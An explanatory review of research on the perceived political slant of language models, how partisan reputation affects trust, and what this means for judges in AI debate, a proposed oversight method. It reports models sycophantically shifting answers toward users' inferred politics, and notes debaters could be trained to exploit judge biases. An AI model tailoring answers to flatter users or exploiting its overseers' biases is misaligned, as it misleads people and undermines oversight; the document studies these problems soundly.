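# Perceived political slant of language models and its effect on user trust

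## What perceived slant is and how it could reach a debate judge

Many people who use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, think the answers lean to one side politically. In the United States, both Democrats and Republicans see most popular models as left-leaning. A model's *perceived slant* is the political lean that readers say they see in its answers. It may affect how much people believe what the model writes. If it does, it could also interfere with *AI debate*, a proposed method of supervising AI systems in which two systems argue opposite sides of a question and a judge picks the winner.

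An experiment could give several hundred Republicans who favour rent caps a paragraph against rent control. Its argument is that a cap helps current tenants, but some owners sell or stop doing repairs, builders invest elsewhere, and after some years the city has fewer decent homes to let. Half of the readers, chosen at random, would see no name attached, and the other half would see the same words attributed to a chatbot they regard as Democratic. If the readers who saw the name changed their minds less, the wording could not explain the difference. They would have applied a *discount*, meaning they gave the message less weight because of who, or what, they thought produced it.

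Parts of this example have precedents in real experiments. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) used rent control as one of six economic topics on which ChatGPT tried to argue Americans out of a belief they held. The belief about rent control was that limits on rent increases improve the amount and quality of affordable housing. In an experiment described in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, Heinbach and colleagues put one text under two names. They gave people an invented article about superfoods and attributed it to either a more or a less reputable German news site.

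### Audits, readers and reputations

People who call a chatbot "biased" may be referring to the result of an audit, something they noticed in its answers, or something they heard about the company. People arguing about chatbots often switch between these meanings.

*Slant* by itself means a systematic lean of a model's answers towards one party's or ideology's positions. Researchers try to measure it with audits, which usually involve giving the model a fixed questionnaire and placing its answers on a left-right scale. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) uses three such questionnaires. One is the Political Compass Test, a 62-item quiz. Another consists of 1,540 questions that the Pew Research Center has asked the American public, so the model's answers can be compared with those of real voters. For each question, Törnberg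 and Schimmel measure whether the spread of the model's answers is closer to the spread among Democrats or among Republicans. They use the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how much probability one would have to shift, and how far along the answer scale, to turn one spread into the other.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) argues that multiple-choice tests cover only a small part of everyday use. The company instead wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from angrily liberal through neutral to angrily conservative, and used a model to grade the replies for five faults. One is asymmetric coverage, which means dwelling on one legitimate perspective and leaving out the others. A reply can have this fault even if all its facts are correct. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests, each approaching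 one topic from opposing sides. A grader model then checks whether the two replies show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

These audits can disagree without any of them being wrong. A model could write equally good essays for and against rent control, do well on paired requests, and still land on the left of the Political Compass when the quiz forces it to choose. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias or agreed way to measure it.

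An audit score is also hard to read as a fact about the model alone, because language models tend to fit their answers to the user's apparent views, a habit researchers call sycophancy. Even a bare questionnaire may suggest a particular sort of user, such as an academic running a study. Törnberg and Schimmel therefore treat the score as a product of both the model and the person it infers is asking. If they are right, a Republican who has let her politics show may get answers about rent control that slant differently from the ones an auditor collected.

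Measuring perceived slant requires asking readers. In the experiment behind the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), about 10,000 Americans compared anonymized answers from 24 models, head to head, on 30 political topics and assessed their partisan slant. In a *blinded* comparison like this one, readers don't see the *label*, meaning the disclosed name, maker or origin of the model, so they can detect a lean only from the text. Their assessments may differ from an audit's findings. A reader can see a lean in a plain fact that her party dislikes, and she can easily miss a lean created by leaving material out.

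Perceived slant can also be a matter of reputation, the politics that people attribute to a model or company by name. DiGiuseppe and Robison ask people directly whether ChatGPT has a strong or weak left-wing bias, a strong or weak right-wing bias, or is relatively neutral. Someone who has never used ChatGPT could have an opinion, picked up from what politicians say about it or from news about who OpenAI's chief executive gives money to.

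In the rent-control example, the perceived slant of the text, the chatbot's slant in an audit, and its reputation can differ. American conservatives argue against rent caps more often than liberals do, so readers who don't know which chatbot wrote the paragraph might well place it on the right, while an audit might place the chatbot on the left. The Republicans in the example think of the chatbot as Democratic, whatever this particular paragraph says. Researchers can test the effect of reputation by changing the name and keeping the text the same, and the effect of perceived slant by hiding the name and varying the text. Someone using a chatbot at home is exposed to both at once, so it is hard to tell from her reaction which one caused it.

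### Credibility, trust and belief

The standard account of why a name should matter goes back to *Communication and Persuasion* (1953), by the psychologists Carl Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley. *Persuasive Communication* (2022), an encyclopedia article, traces the habit of analysing persuasion by source, message and audience to that book, and suggests that the field might not exist without it. Hovland, Janis and Kelley split a source's credibility into expertise and trustworthiness. *The Effect of Top-Level Domains and Advertisements on Health Web Site Credibility* defines expertise as a communicator's ability to know the truth about a topic. Trustworthiness depends on whether the communicator wants to tell the truth or bend it for some private end. A landlords' lobbyist may know more about rent law than anyone else in the room and still score badly on trustworthiness.

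A chatbot's partisan reputation can make people doubt its trustworthiness and, to some extent, its expertise. A Republican may accept that the chatbot knows more about housing economics than she does, but suspect that it is selective about what it tells her. The two doubts are harder to separate for software than for people. Because a chatbot has no obvious motives, people may instead suspect those who run the company or the text used to train the model. Suspicion of the training text is closer to a doubt about expertise, because a model that learned mostly from one side's writing could give a distorted picture without anybody intending it. The warnings that DiGiuseppe and Robison show people before the conversation draw on both ideas. The milder one describes skewed training data, and the stronger one adds the political donations and statements of OpenAI's chief executive.

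*The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026), a study of chatbots introduced as American or Chinese, divides trust in AI in a similar way. *Functionality trust* is confidence that the system is competent and useful, and *human-like trust* is confidence in its benevolence, integrity and intentions. A person can have a lot of one kind and little of the other.

All of this concerns what people think of the source. Whether they believe the message is a separate matter, and researchers measure it separately. To get at trust as a stated attitude, they ask: how much do you trust chatbots like ChatGPT to give you reliable information? To get at belief change, they ask how strongly someone agrees with a claim about rent control, let the chatbot make its case, ask again, and take the difference. The discount in the sense used here is about belief change, and one can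 write it as a ratio. Let Δ₀ be the average change among people who saw no label and Δ₁ the average change among people who saw one. Then

discount = 1 − Δ₁/Δ₀.

In a hypothetical example, if agreement falls by one point on a five-step scale without the name and by half a point with it, the discount is 50%. If it falls by one point either way, the discount is zero, even if people criticize the chatbot afterwards.

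People might well give a chatbot a low rating and still be persuaded by its argument. The rating can be a small show of party loyalty, while the point about builders investing elsewhere persuades because it makes sense by itself. *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* ties trust, in the strict sense, to depending on someone and taking a risk by doing so, and nobody takes a risk by rating ChatGPT. Someone may also call a chatbot perfectly fair and still not change their mind because of *motivated reasoning*, which means weighing evidence so as to protect a conclusion or loyalty one already has. A label can therefore change stated trust without changing beliefs, or the reverse, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

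### The judge in an AI debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Developers train AI systems partly by having people judge the output, which stops working when the output is too complicated for people to judge. Debate uses a second AI system to point out the flaws. Two AI *debaters* see the same question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A *judge* then reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. That debater wins and the other loses. The judge is normally less capable than the debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes debate as one way a less capable evaluator might oversee a more capable model.

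In the original proposal, the debaters choose what to defend and may defend the same answer. Experimenters tend to assign opposite sides because they want to know whether a debater defending the truth can beat a determined opponent. In their own tests, Irving and colleagues made one debater honest and the other a liar, and in the 2024 experiment the models had to argue for the right answer exactly half the time. "AI debate" here means the version with assigned sides.

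The hope behind debate is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In an example from Irving and colleagues, one debater proposes Alaska for a holiday, the other proposes Bali, and the judge likes the sound of Bali. The first debater replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge had not thought about passports and didn't need to, because the debaters found the deciding point and the judge only had to weigh that. The argument could have gone many other ways, but if both debaters are strong and each made its best case, this exchange is evidence of how the others would have gone.

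In a mathematical version of debate, a fast algorithm H replaces the judge and returns a verdict on a question q. If a single system offers one statement x and H checks it, the system can settle the questions for which a convincing x exists, written ∃x H(q, x). Computer scientists call this class NP. If an opponent can reply with y, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that H must accept some statement x whatever the reply. More rounds extend the class up to PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy, since it assumes perfect play.

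Even as an analogy, it shows the problem with labels. H takes only the question and the statements as inputs, not the speaker's name. A judge who discounts statements because of a label ℓ is a different function, H(q, x, y, ℓ). The argument gives no assurance about a judge whose verdict changes with ℓ while everything else stays fixed, so a debater could find the statement that survives every reply and still lose.

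Losing a round unfairly is probably the smaller harm, because in the proposal debaters also learn from the verdicts. If judges mark down a debater for sounding like the other party, training will favour debaters that sound like the judge's own party, whether or not their arguments improve. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe debate as an amplifier that extends a good judge's reasoning but rewards debaters for exploiting a bad judge's biases. They suspect that the method fails below some threshold of ability, an idea that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes up. Judges may be prone to marking debaters down in this way because they know less than the debaters, and people who cannot check a message for themselves have more reason to go by who sent it.

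Hiding the debaters' names would keep reputation from influencing the judge, but a political slant in the wording still could. If both debaters are copies of one model, which Irving and colleagues suggest as a way to match their strength, they share a name and its reputation. This is a guess, but a judge might then put less trust in the copy whose assigned side fits that reputation, or more trust because that copy at least seems sincere.

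When a question has a known answer, researchers can detect whether a debater's name sways the judge. The 2024 experiment used questions about a story that only the debaters could read in full, so the experimenters could count how often the judge picked the right side. The rent control question has no known answer. Part of the dispute is factual, about how caps affect building. Another part is about how to weigh the security of sitting tenants against the chances of newcomers, and there researchers can't tell a verdict based on the debater's name from one based on the judge's values. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that one can believe debate works for telling cats from dogs and doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

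One partial check on a debate judge is to swap the speaker labels on the same transcript and see whether the verdict changes. Irving and Askell describe a similar experiment, in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés and varied whether the applicant's name sounded White or African American. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a call, but most people would agree that the name should not decide it. Likewise, if swapping the labels changes the verdict, the judge is reacting to the speaker, though the test cannot show which verdict was right.

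Whether judges would behave like this depends on how readers treat a source whose politics they dislike, and there are two opposed views on this. DiGiuseppe and Robison hold that once people think a chatbot favours the *out-party*, the party they do not support, its arguments do less to change their minds. A debater could then lose because of its name. Liu and colleagues, who used national rather than partisan labels, hold that people can withhold trust from a source and still take in its arguments. In that case, a judge might complain about a debater's maker but still vote for the better argument. However, a judge has to name a winner openly, which is perhaps closer to rating a speaker than to privately changing one's mind.

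## How people of each party rate answers when the model is not named

To measure how a chatbot's name affects people's reactions to its arguments, researchers need to know how people react to the text without the name. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall released the main study of these reactions in May 2025. The Polarization Research Lab's dashboard is based on this experiment. Hall describes the project in his essay *AI's Political Architecture* as the largest independent assessment of how Americans perceive bias in AI models' political answers.

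### From ratings to a slant score

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. Other researchers had given models political quizzes, but Hall objected that nobody uses a chatbot that way, and the team wanted answers like those a typical user might see. Shibu (2025), in *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models*, quotes one question about whether the United States should enact additional tariffs and another about whether to raise the federal minimum wage significantly or leave it at its current level. The team also asked respondents what else they would ask a chatbot and added some of their suggestions, according to Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*.

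The 10,007 respondents compared anonymous answers in pairs and made 180,126 assessments, averaging 18 per respondent and at least 250 per combination of model and topic. Grimmer explained in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that the team asked which answer was more biased, or whether both or neither were biased, and then asked about the direction of the bias.

Asking people to look for bias may well lead them to find more of it than they would notice in ordinary use. They can choose "neither", but someone comparing two answers for bias is still more alert to politics than someone who just wants to know about the minimum wage.

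A model's slant score is an average of these verdicts, and a negative score means a lean towards the Democrats. The simplest version would count a verdict of Democratic slant as −1, no slant as 0 and Republican slant as +1. With D Democratic verdicts, R Republican verdicts and N verdicts in all,

slant score = (R − D)/N.

OpenAI's o3 model scored −0.17, which on this simple scale would mean 17 more Democratic than Republican verdicts in every hundred. That could result from 17 Democratic verdicts and no Republican ones, or from 40 and 23. Similarly, a score near zero could mean that nearly everyone found the answers neutral, or that two groups saw opposite slants that cancelled out. The overall average therefore means little without the breakdown by party.

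### Results by company and party

On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models from all eight companies, while Democrats saw a milder one in seven of the eight.

Democrats and Republicans both placed the models on the left. Partisanship does seem to affect how much slant people see, but it can't explain why both parties see it on the same side. The Democrats' ratings are more informative because, if people simply called an answer biased when they disagreed with it, Republicans would still have placed the models on the left, but Democrats would have placed them on the right or seen no slant.

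OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived lean, about four times that of Google's. Models from xAI, Elon Musk's company, came second among respondents of both parties. Harrison reports that average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. According to Fox Business, respondents saw OpenAI's o3 as leaning left on 27 of 30 topics and neutral on the other three. They saw Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as neutral on 21, left-leaning on six and right-leaning on three, with an average of −0.02.

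The "four times" figure makes the difference seem larger than it is, because dividing by a score as close to zero as Google's gives a large ratio. Between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the ratio is more than eight. If scores can run from −1 to +1, even o3 is much closer to neutral than to the Democratic end.

The team repeated the survey with the major models available by late summer 2025. Hall reports that respondents rated every model except Gemini as noticeably left-leaning, and that they now placed xAI's chatbot Grok furthest to the left. Republicans again saw more left slant than independents and Democrats did, but Democrats also saw a left slant in three of the five models for which Hall gives a breakdown.

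Grok has a conservative reputation, but respondents who didn't know it had written the text rated its text as the most left-wing of all. Because nobody saw a model's name, the study can't show whether naming Grok would have changed that rating. It also measured what people thought of the answers, but not whether the answers changed anyone's mind. DiGiuseppe and Robison did measure that, using a chatbot that people knew was ChatGPT.

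Audits also differ on where Grok falls politically. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used 31 models' answers to survey questions to compare them with legislators, and found Grok models the most conservative on average. This may be compatible with readers rating Grok's answers as liberal, because the research teams tested different versions, and a model can pick fairly conservative options in a survey while writing paragraphs that most readers see as liberal. The models as a group also lean left, so the most conservative of them could still be left of center.

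### What makes an answer look slanted

One of the 30 questions was whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. The answer from Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, supported abolition on the grounds that the death penalty gives people no second chance and that removing it "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable". Respondents rated this answer well to the left. An answer from a Google model acknowledged uncertainty, gave strong arguments for both sides and concluded that the states remain divided. Respondents rated it neutral. They rated an answer from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-slanted.

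The slant in Qwen's answer comes from the value it puts first and from what it leaves out, including victims' families and the possibility that executions deter murder. A fact-checker would find no errors in the passage. Respondents could detect the slant without knowing any criminology, as long as they knew what the other side usually brings up. This may also explain why Democrats could see it. A Democrat who opposes the death penalty has heard the deterrence argument many times and can notice that it is missing.

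To reduce the perceived slant, the team then instructed the models to take a neutral stance. The new answers used more words like "balance", "complex" and "sides", and respondents saw less slant in them. The Polarization Research Lab reports that the reduction was especially large among Republicans. Respondents said they trusted the more neutral answers more, and Republicans reported a modest increase in interest in using the models.

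This test is better evidence about trust than the rest of the study because the researchers changed the text themselves. Still, a Republican saying she might use a chatbot more doesn't show that she will use it or believe its answers about an issue such as rent control. The instruction also changed several features of the answers at once. The models presented the other side, hedged more and often avoided a recommendation, and respondents might have liked only one of these changes.

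In the late-summer survey, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated the quality of answers much higher when they were rated as unslanted than when they were rated as slanted either way. Hall takes this as a sign that people don't want a chatbot that flatters their politics. But readers may call an answer unslanted because they like it, which could explain some of the pattern. This is less of a concern in the test with the neutral instruction, because the researchers knew which answers they had tried to make neutral.

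In the same data, Republicans rated Republican-slanted answers higher than Democrats and independents did, and Democrats did the same for Democratic-slanted answers. This partisan gap matters more for AI debate than the shared preference for neutrality. A debater has to argue its assigned side, so it can't write the balanced paragraph that everyone prefers. A general dislike of one-sided text would lower both debaters' ratings, but a judge who is more lenient towards her own party's slant would favour one of them, even with the names hidden. Her higher rating could be legitimate, because judges are supposed to reward convincing arguments and a Republican may find a conservative argument more convincing.

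### Is perceived slant a valid measure?

People may mistake facts for slant. For example, an answer might include evidence that tariffs raise prices. In the United States in 2025, that evidence could count against a Republican president's policy, so readers might rate the answer as left-leaning even if it was entirely true.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall anticipated this objection. They chose topics on which people disagree mostly about values, which facts alone can't resolve, and they point out that members of both parties saw slant on many topics. The choice of topics is the stronger defence. It works well for the death penalty, where people who agree on the evidence can still disagree about what the state should do, but less well for tariffs or the minimum wage, where much of the disagreement is about the policy's effects.

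Agreement between the parties about an answer's slant doesn't show whether the answer is accurate. A Democrat can agree with Republicans that a statement is slanted towards the Democrats and still think it true. In Harrison's article, Hall accepts that an answer can seem neutral and be wrong, or seem slanted and be right. He and his colleagues planned to test questions with clear factual answers next. He suggested that readers might hear bias in the tone of "I'll just tell you facts".

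Because the topics were chosen for value conflict, the "18 of 30 questions" result applies to a list of political disputes and can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary user sees a slanted answer. People ask chatbots about recipes and spreadsheets far more than about birthright citizenship.

Another worry is that neutrality can favour the status quo. An answer that says only that the states are divided on the death penalty gives the reader no reason to change the law in either direction. Hall concedes this and says there is "no clean solution". His essay draws a comparison with the Fairness Doctrine, a 1949 American rule that required broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Critics said the rule led stations to avoid such issues altogether.

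Balance can also become absurd. In 2024, a user asked Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's meme tweets had done more harm to society, and Gemini left it to each person to decide. Hall proposes that models set out the main perspectives when a question depends on values and state a conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming. He admits that it is very hard to decide which questions belong in which group. On many political topics, people disagree about that as well.

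An answer may also look neutral because it leaves out unusual opinions. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, tried to measure how many of the reasonable views on a question an answer includes. They recruited 1,208 Americans, who wrote down their own opinions, voted on one another's statements and rated how well answers from eight models represented their views. The researchers used the votes to sort people into groups with distinct viewpoints. They counted a viewpoint as covered if its holders gave the answer an average of at least 4 out of 5, and defined

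coverage = viewpoints covered / viewpoints found.

Participants held six viewpoints on a question about gun control. An answer that represented only two of them, support for stricter laws and one mixed position, would score 2/6, or 0.33, even though about two-thirds of participants held one of those two views.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues took fifteen of their questions from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study, and seven models appeared in both studies, so they could compare how neutral readers found each model with how many viewpoints it covered. Models that readers had seen as more neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints, with a correlation of −0.41. With only seven models, this correlation could easily be due to chance. Poole-Dayan and colleagues' explanation is still plausible. A generic centrist answer gives readers little to object to, while an answer that includes a minority's view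 may look biased by comparison.

These objections are serious for anyone who wants to use reader ratings to decide whether a model is fair, or to regulate it, but they matter less for a study of trust. If a reader wrongly sees a true statement about tariffs as partisan and gives it less weight, the loss of trust is still real. The same would apply to a judge in an AI debate.

### Audits of the answers themselves

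In June 2026 the Washington Post checked whether answers from six chatbots contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 presented only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as built on conservative principles, did so in 50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers.

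OpenAI and Google are at the same ends of this ranking as in the first reader survey, but the middle is different. Readers in 2025 had seen DeepSeek as close to neutral. They had put Grok furthest left that summer, but it gave more right-leaning answers than any other model in the Post's test. The models in that test were about a year newer, so some of this change may be real. But the Post also classified the arguments in each answer instead of asking a sample of the public how the answers came across, so its test is an audit of slant and provides no direct evidence about perceived slant.

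The audit is also fragile. The Post had told the models to write an essay of no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade level, without a title. A critique, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, repeated the experiment, removing these instructions in steps and then dropping questions that didn't divide the parties, such as whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory. It kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one.

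| Answers with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Repeated without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Repeated without any of the instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| The same, without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

A 30-word limit matters because it leaves a model little room to present a second side. The critic also suspects that the word "essay" matters, since it may suggest writing that argues for one position, but the differences in that test were within the margin of error.

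The critic did not conclude that GPT-5.5 is neutral. When newer models rescored its answers to the mainstream questions by a stricter standard, 72.6% showed at least some preference for the left, although only 21.1% failed to treat right-leaning arguments seriously. An answer can therefore present both sides, pass the Post's test and still favor one side. Readers asked about bias might notice that preference, so GPT-5.5 could look more slanted to them than the last row of the table suggests.

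All of these tests used the same answers for every user, but a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may answer a Republican and a Democrat differently. A Princeton team examined this in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), for the Algorithms+Elections Project. From 31 October to 3 November 2026, just before the midterm elections, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races let a browser extension ask political questions from their own accounts. The extension asked each question twice with memory on and twice with it off. The repeats showed how much ChatGPT's answers vary even when the memory setting stays the same.

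Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side) without knowing which answers had drawn on memory. With memory on, answers moved slightly towards the user's own party, by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, or around a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. Individual answers could move much further. One Michigan Democrat, who cared most about protecting democracy, got an answer rated 0 with memory off, but with memory on the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. The judges found an outright recommendation in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The Algorithms+Elections Project, which describes its analysis as preliminary, attributes most of the shift to what the answers emphasized.

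Törnberg and Schimmel had already found that models adapt this way when the asker's politics are stated outright. Without that cue, all six models they tested gave answers closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 57 to 63% of the Pew questions, and on 75 to 82% of those that most divide the parties. When they described the asker as a conservative, the models' answers moved right, and the models that started furthest left tended to move most. The rightward shifts outweighed the leftward ones by a factor of eight.

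Neither team asked users whether the answers seemed slanted.

Personalization may make answers more slanted while making them look less slanted to the user, since a Republican will find less to object to in an answer that has moved towards her party.

### The companies' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of their own models in autumn 2025, while the Trump administration was campaigning against what it called "woke AI", and both reported good results. OpenAI scores bias from 0 to 1. It found 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Bias was rare on neutral or slightly slanted questions and moderate on emotionally charged ones. Angry liberal questions distorted the answers more than angry conservative ones did. OpenAI also applied the test to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any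 sign of political bias.

That figure can be consistent with a survey in which respondents saw o3 lean left on 27 of 30 topics, because the two cover different sets of questions. Most of ChatGPT's traffic has nothing to do with politics, and OpenAI itself gives the rarity of politically slanted questions as one reason for the low rate. The survey consisted entirely of political disputes. The scores also measure different things. OpenAI's adds up faults such as stating personal opinions or inflaming the user, and a high score doesn't indicate which party benefits.

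Anthropic's test checks whether a model handles requests from opposing political sides equally well. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) notes that the test covered American politics and only single exchanges, so it could miss a slant that develops over a conversation. According to *Anthropic details how it measures Claude’s wokeness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% for even-handedness and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 94%, compared with 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

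In both tests a language model grades the responses, and the choice of grader can matter. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 regraded a sample of 250 prompts. The graders differed most on Llama 4, which had also scored lowest in the main test. They were in effect applying different ideas of fairness, since GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of responses as even-handed when one of them was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

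Hall calls the companies' tests serious and thoughtful but objects to their grading themselves. He argues that a model that picked up a political lean in training may not detect that lean in its own answers or in another model's, and that the public has little reason to believe a company's grades for its own product. He also cites research he did with colleagues, which found that models' ratings of political bias often differ from those of ordinary Americans reading the same text. A model could follow an instruction to write more neutrally, and people noticed the difference, but models did poorly at predicting which answers people would call biased.

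The main argument for using models to grade answers is that surveying thousands of people is slow and too expensive to repeat for every new model, as Hall acknowledges. He suggests surveying small groups from time to time and training a model to predict their ratings, though in May 2025 he thought no model could yet do this accurately.

Later results are mixed. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares the average score of three model judges with that of three human annotators on 100 answers and finds a correlation of 0.626, which means the model scores account for about 39% of the variation in the human scores. This was a hard test, because the researchers deliberately picked the kind of answer on which their model judges agreed least. But the annotators were three volunteers from the researchers' own lab, so agreement with them is weak evidence of agreement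 with Republicans and Democrats at large. Poole-Dayan and colleagues got closer to human results, with a rank correlation of 0.88, when they used a model to predict how well people would feel an answer represented them. However, they gave the model examples of people's actual ratings, and feeling represented by an answer is different from seeing slant in it.

This also matters for the Princeton audit, because AI judges supplied its slant ratings. Its main finding is more reliable than the individual scores because it compares answers with and without memory. If a judge rates every answer half a point too far to the right, the error cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. But an estimate of how far left ChatGPT is overall would be off by that half point.

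### Outside the United States

The American ratings place every answer between two parties, so they can't be applied directly to a country with six or seven. An answer that supports public health insurance sounds left-wing in Texas, but the same position is ordinary conservative policy in much of Europe, so a reader there could see the answer as neutral.

Miyazaki and Hall had five models recommend Japanese parties to invented voters with varying backgrounds and policy views, collecting 36,300 observations. Policy views shifted the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while demographic details such as gender and region shifted them by at most seven. For invented voters with left-leaning views, all five models converged on the Japanese Communist Party, even though other parties held identical positions on the relevant issues. Miyazaki and Hall attribute this to the information environment,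 roughly what the models could find or had learned about each party.

The American surveys were not designed to catch this kind of lean, a preference for one party among several on the same side. The finding is also about output, so it does not show whether Japanese voters would notice anything odd in the advice. A voter who saw only her own recommendation would have nothing to compare it with. OpenAI began with American English and says that early results from other regions show the same main forms of bias, but a model graded those results too.

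## How models and their makers acquire a partisan reputation

Respondents in the blinded surveys could judge only the text. Outside an experiment, people also hear what politicians say about chatbots, how their owners advertise them and which candidates the executives support.

### The "woke AI" charge and the federal rules

President Donald Trump has often called AI "woke", meaning socially progressive. On 23 July 2025 he signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order cites three incidents. One major model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings when users asked for pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people, though it did so for other races. In the third, a model's answer was that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

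The order doesn't name any of these models or their makers, so its accusation applies to AI in general. The accusation gives Republicans who believe it a reason to distrust chatbots, but no reason to trust one chatbot more than another.

Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". *Truth-seeking* requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. *Ideological neutrality* requires them to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find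 out about them.

That exception leaves some room for an openly slanted model. A vendor can be transparent about its model's judgments by disclosing, for example, the system prompt, the standing instructions the company gives the model. The word "intentionally" also excludes any slant that a model merely picks up from its training text.

Every new contract must include the two principles. If a vendor breaks them and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for decommissioning the system. The order covers only what the government buys, and under it the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market.

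The detailed rules came on 11 December 2025 from Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to request four things from anyone selling them a language model:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes such things as training, known risks and test scores
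- resources that help users work with the product
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

An agency that wants more assurance may also ask for system prompts, details of any training done abroad, and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memorandum exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

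The memorandum sets no minimum score for models and lists the bias tests as optional. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite a Reuters headline from the same day, "US to mandate AI vendors measure political bias for federal sales". Far more people probably saw such headlines than read the memorandum, so the public could easily conclude that the government had found a bias and ordered companies to measure it.

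Hickok (2026) criticizes the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, has since drafted its own contract clause. The March 2026 draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that a model followed the principles. The June draft would require them to ensure it without that qualifier, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) dates the later draft to 17 June and describes it as a proposal.

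It is unclear what would violate the executive order. Allyn (2025), covering the order for NPR, quoted a technologist who wondered whether a statement about the importance of measles vaccination was now politically charged. The technologist thought companies might still have to change their models because future federal contracts could be worth a lot of money.

Fox News' *Conservatives say AI chatbots being weaponized* covers studies by the Media Research Center, a right-leaning group, and conservative critics who accuse ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude of a liberal slant or of relying on left-leaning news sources. However, respondents who didn't know which model they were rating had judged Gemini's answers close to neutral.

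### Grok's branding and its answers

Elon Musk blames AI's left-wing bias on "woke" training data, and in 2023 he called for a "TruthGPT". His company later released the chatbot Grok. Dolan (2025) reports in *Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite "anti-woke" branding* that Grok's creators and supporters often described it as more "truthful" and "less censored" than its rivals. Musk has also vowed to make Grok politically neutral, but Hall notes in *AI's Political Architecture* that hasty changes led Grok to embrace the name "MechaHitler" in its answers.

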